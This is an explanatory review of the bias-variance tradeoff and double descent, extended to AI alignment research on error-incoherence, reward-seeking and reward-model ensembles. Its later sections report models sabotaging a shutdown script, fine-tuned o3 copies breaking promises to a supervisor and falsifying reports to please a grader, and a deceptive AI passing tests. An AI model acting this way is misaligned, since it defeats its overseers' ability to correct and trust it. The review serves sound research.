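Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, avoided that overlap by splitting the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves of 25,000. They did this three times and trained six copies of ResNet34, a 34-layer network, at each width from an eighth of the standard size to four times it. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. They found this pattern with every network and data set they tried, and noted that it is also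 visible in some of Neal and colleagues' plots.

Whether double descent appears in an experiment depends on how large the variance is relative to the bias. In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, bias was much larger than variance, so total error fell steadily as width increased. Adding wrong labels raised the peak in variance enough that total error fell, rose, and then fell again.

The effect of depth matched the textbook tradeoff more closely. Networks with more layers had lower bias and higher variance, though the changes in variance were only around 0.01. When Yang and colleagues tested the networks on images with blur, noise and other corruptions, bias and variance both rose, but most of the extra error was bias.

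In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) worked out mathematically what causes the peak in very large random-feature models. Some variance comes from the training data alone and some from the random weights alone. The rest comes from their interaction, since the effect of a particular training set depends on which random weights the model has. Only the variance from this interaction grows without limit at the threshold.

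Averaging the predictions of many models with different random weights therefore removes the peak, and so does averaging models trained on different samples. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging several real networks helped considerably near the threshold. In Adlam and Pennington's model, noisy labels make the peak worse but are not necessary for it. They also showed that the method Neal and colleagues used to split the variance is ambiguous. It would attribute the peak to randomness in training, but applying it in the opposite order would attribute the peak to the data.

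### What the experiments refuted

Neal and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff may not exist as networks get wider. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) responded that, at least outside neural networks, the tradeoff's apparent failure comes from a misleading way of counting parameters.

Curth and colleagues' clearest example is an experiment by Belkin and colleagues with decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and make one prediction per leaf. Belkin's team first added leaves to a single tree. When that tree could grow no further, they added more trees and averaged the predictions. Both steps add parameters, but Curth and colleagues found different effects when they varied them separately. Error kept falling as they added trees, while adding leaves produced either the usual U-shaped error curve or one that fell and flattened. By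 switching from leaves to trees at a different point, they could move the double descent peak or remove it.

Curth and colleagues made a similar argument about linear regression. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to fitting n coefficients to n features constructed from all the inputs. Adding inputs improves those features without increasing the number of coefficients. They therefore proposed an effective number of parameters, which stops rising past the threshold. When they plotted error against this number, the U-shaped curve returned. This is a good explanation of their results for trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression, but the measurements of wide neural networks need a separate explanation.

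Another response is to explain the second descent by inductive bias. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that existing theory can account for it through soft inductive biases, which favor some solutions without ruling out the rest. Belkin and colleagues had given a similar explanation, illustrated by fitting a curve through ten points. With 40 random features the curve swung widely between the points, but with 4,000 it was much smoother and its coefficients were smaller overall. The larger model could represent more functions, including smoother ones, and the minimum-norm rule selected one of those. A smoother curve predicts better only if the true function is also fairly smooth. Belkin and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers did not fully understand which solutions ordinary neural-network training favors.

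These explanations are compatible with the measurements. Double descent refutes both the rule that variance keeps rising with the number of parameters and the advice to avoid models that fit their training data perfectly. It does not affect the bias–variance decomposition, which Yang and colleagues used to calculate bias by subtracting variance from total error. It also does not affect the lower bounds of Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber. A weaker claim, that more flexibility increases variance when flexibility is measured properly, is harder to test because researchers have not agreed on a measure.

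The peak seems to matter little for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how these models' error changes with size, and suggests early stopping and the usual training method as possible reasons. Very large data sets may be another, since a model that never comes close to fitting its training data exactly has not reached the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that exactly fitting ImageNet, about a million labeled images in a thousand classes, could take a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had. Below the threshold, error can still fall steadily with size if bias is the larger component, so the smooth curves for language models do not show whether their variance is rising or falling.

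## What the tradeoff implies for safe and aligned AI

The bias–variance decomposition describes a system's average squared error, measured against a chosen target over a chosen range of cases. Safety often depends on things the average leaves out. Suppose one system is off by 1 every time, while another is right 9,999 times in 10,000 and off by 100 once. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but if an error of 100 kills a patient, only the first system is acceptable. Performance can also change with the conditions, as it did when Yang and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted images.

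For alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, the choice of target matters most. Suppose a company trains an assistant to give the answers that users will rate highly. With enough data, it may predict ratings with almost no bias or variance. If users prefer flattery to the truth, the assistant will then flatter them reliably, and only someone who compares its answers with the truth, rather than with the ratings, will find the bias.

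The tradeoff therefore does not show that aligned AI is impossible, and escaping it would not make AI aligned. The main alignment work that uses the decomposition addresses the narrower question of whether AI systems fail in the same way each time.

### Consistent and inconsistent failure

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that the classic fear of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal assumes that the AI would pursue that goal very consistently. Humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are often "a hot mess" of conflicting aims. To test whether this applies to AI, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, defined error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

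error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors are pure scatter around the right answer.

Two models can each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong in different ways. A consistent model always misses the same fifth of the questions, while an erratic model has a 20% chance of error on every question. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the target is always 1. The erratic model's average score on each question is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

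| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Errors, single run | Errors, majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Erratic | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 20% | 5.8% |

A majority vote helps the erratic model because the vote fails only if at least three of the five runs are wrong. It doesn't help the consistent model, whose runs all give the same answer.

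Error-incoherence can rise as a model improves. If the erratic model's chance of error is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. Reducing its error rate from 20% to 1% raises its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.99, even though its answers vary much less.

Hägele and colleagues make clear that they are not measuring the classical tradeoff. Geman and colleagues retrained a learner on many different training sets, whereas Hägele and colleagues took a finished model and varied its prompts and the random sampling of its output. If a model learned a mistake from an unlucky training set and repeats it every time, that mistake counts as variance in the classical analysis but as bias in theirs. Their results therefore cannot show whether reducing bias during learning increases variance.

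### What the experiments found

They tested models current in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, including some about whether the models had a survival instinct. Each question was run at least 30 times.

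On every task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent but about as accurate. This comparison controls for difficulty but not for everything about a question. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. The extra incoherence might then come from the question rather than from any effect of long reasoning on the model.

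The effect of model size on incoherence depended on the task. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned about them. On the questions that needed little reasoning, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, bias fell faster with size than variance did, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

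Size had a clearer effect in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then continued from its own earlier steps. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

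Averaging several answers reduced incoherence. When o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, averaging the answers in groups of up to 32 reduced variance in proportion to the group size and left bias unchanged. Setting the models to reason more helped only slightly, and did not help Sonnet 4. But averaging is impractical for many agents, because they take actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a file.

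Hägele and colleagues suggest from these results that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They still worry about bias, which they divide into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They expect greater capability to shrink variance and the first gap, but not the second, so a badly chosen objective could eventually cause most of the error. They therefore recommend relatively more work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how people or programs grade it.

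### The dispute over what it means

The paper drew quick criticism on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent by that measure, and RobertM saw no reason to conclude that such a model would not pursue harmful goals.

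One of the paper's authors replied in the thread that such a model would still be less worrying, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time. That is reasonable for failures the tests can reveal. RobertM raised a harder case, a deceptive AI that behaves well during testing. The author answered that this would count as bias, since the AI would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. But it would do so only outside the tests, so its measured bias could be close to zero and its few errors in the tests could look random.

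They also disagreed about model size. RobertM pointed out that for Google's Gemma3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions in one test and rose only slightly on the hardest group. The author replied that incoherence showed a robust increase with size in two of the three experimental settings. However, Hägele and colleagues summarize the results for existing language models as mixed. The increases come from the artificial optimization task and from a survey in which experts judged smarter systems to be less coherent.

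Another commenter, David Johnston, defended the paper's relevance to alignment. He argued that an AI with strong general abilities and the wrong goal should work out the best way to achieve that goal and do it nearly every time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are evidence that a system is not this kind of AI, though Johnston considered the evidence extremely weak. A further comment noted that acting randomly is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where an opponent can exploit a pattern, so variation alone does not show that a system is confused.

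*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that the measure lumps together problems that need different fixes. An agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for a danger it could easily have found, or have the wrong values. The post proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears, but reports no results. An agent that never checks for danger could also fail the same way every time, which would count as bias.

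In response to the criticism, *The Hot Mess of AI* replaced "incoherence" in its abstract with "error-incoherence". One author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure, and another apologized for a hastily written blog post. The revised post explains that the measure describes what a model's errors consist of, not how often it makes them.

### Evidence from newer models

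Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of experiments on the leading models of late 2026. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It argues that a coherent model may give different answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. In one earlier experiment, models working through problems sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. Most of this resistance disappeared when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the work.

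Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model group the answers into positions, treating two positions as different only if one person couldn't sincerely hold both. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's Fable, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves far more.

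These results do not contradict Hägele and colleagues' main finding, because a model that rarely contradicts itself can still make errors that are mostly random. Graham and colleagues also criticize the finding more directly, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in Hägele and colleagues' own raw data. The apparent effect of capability on consistency therefore depends heavily on the measure.

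Agents' results on long tasks still vary a good deal between runs. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks, the share of tasks on which an agent's score changed ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, about a fifth of the variation in Sonnet's scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and these differences were concentrated in a minority of tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often failed tasks they had shown they could solve, and that reasoning models had improved less in reliability than in accuracy.

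*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) comes closer to separating bias from variance. Agents tended to take the same wrong path on tasks they always failed, while on tasks they sometimes completed, they drifted from a successful approach in some runs. Better monitoring during a run could help with the drift, but fixing the consistent failures requires a more capable model.

### Training that makes errors systematic

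Some training appears to make a model's errors more consistent. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

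Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. Copies of the late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test involving falsified reports showed the same pattern. Later versions also matched the grader's coding-style preferences more on average, though the increase was uneven across tasks.

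Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking. Describing it as bias is an inference from their results. If the target is to keep the promise and the whole test counts as one question, error-incoherence is again 1 minus the failure rate. For the late copy whose documents favored completion, that is 0.13, so most of the error is bias. A majority vote of five runs would break the promise even more often, about 98% of the time.

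The late copy whose documents favored honesty has an error-incoherence of 0.91. Anyone who tested only that copy would see occasional, mostly random failures, although both copies came from the same version of o3. This makes RobertM's objection about deception more concrete, because a low measured bias may depend on what the model has learned about its grader. However, the documents were artificial, and both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

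### Averaging the graders

The grader is sometimes a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers can train several reward models and average their scores. Suppose each model's error on an answer is a shared part s plus an individual part with mean zero and variance v. If the individual parts are independent, the average of k models has an expected squared error of

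s² + v/k

Adding models reduces only the second term. Disagreement between models can warn developers about individual errors, but the shared error causes no disagreement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When a language model is optimized too hard against a single small reward model, its score from that model keeps rising while its gold score falls. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of small models, or subtracting a penalty for their disagreement, almost eliminated this problem when the system chose the best of many candidate answers. But the experiment treated the gold model as correct by definition, so it could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the smaller ones.

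*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such shared errors in ensembles of reward models. The ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately and not only fine-tuned separately. But they did not eliminate reward hacking, because every member shared some flaws, such as favoring answers written as lists. This problem may get worse with more capable models, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

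Different training data can reduce some shared errors, but it cannot settle every question about what people want. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey describes an indistinguishability problem, in which different preferences can produce the same behavior. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or may wrongly believe that the elevator is broken. Watching them take the stairs more times will not show which explanation is right, but what would help them depends on the answer. By contrast, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber proved lower bounds on variance that fall toward zero as data accumulates.

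### Inductive bias in large models

When several explanations fit the data, the choice between them depends on inductive bias. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, used double descent to argue that inductive bias remains important as models grow. Past the interpolation threshold, all the models fit the training data perfectly, so a larger model's better predictions cannot come from a closer fit. Hubinger concluded that they must come from the preferences built into the training process. If those preferences roughly favor simplicity, then among models that fit the data perfectly, larger ones are in some sense simpler.

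Hubinger was concerned about mesa-optimization, in which a trained model searches for ways to achieve a goal, possibly one that differs from its training objective. A general search procedure can be a compact way to handle many situations. Hubinger argued that if training favors simple solutions more strongly as models grow, larger models may be more likely to work this way.

A commenter called samsamoa replied that double descent disappears when developers stop training at the best moment, as they do in realistic settings. Hubinger agreed about early stopping but thought double descent still helped explain why larger models are better. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their training data, so behavior past that threshold would not matter much. Shah also thought the case for mesa-optimization should not depend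 on such behavior, since humans pursue goals even though their brains also have too few parameters to fit all their data.

John Maxwell questioned the word "simple", which can mean either smooth or easy to describe. A smooth function can take a long description, and a square wave is easy to describe but not smooth. Hubinger's argument about mesa-optimizers depends on training favoring functions with short descriptions. Belkin and colleagues explained double descent by smoothness and small coefficients, so their explanation gives little support to that premise.

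Inductive bias matters in large models even without double descent. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards can behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. If they behave identically throughout training, they receive the same scores, and inductive bias determines which one training produces.
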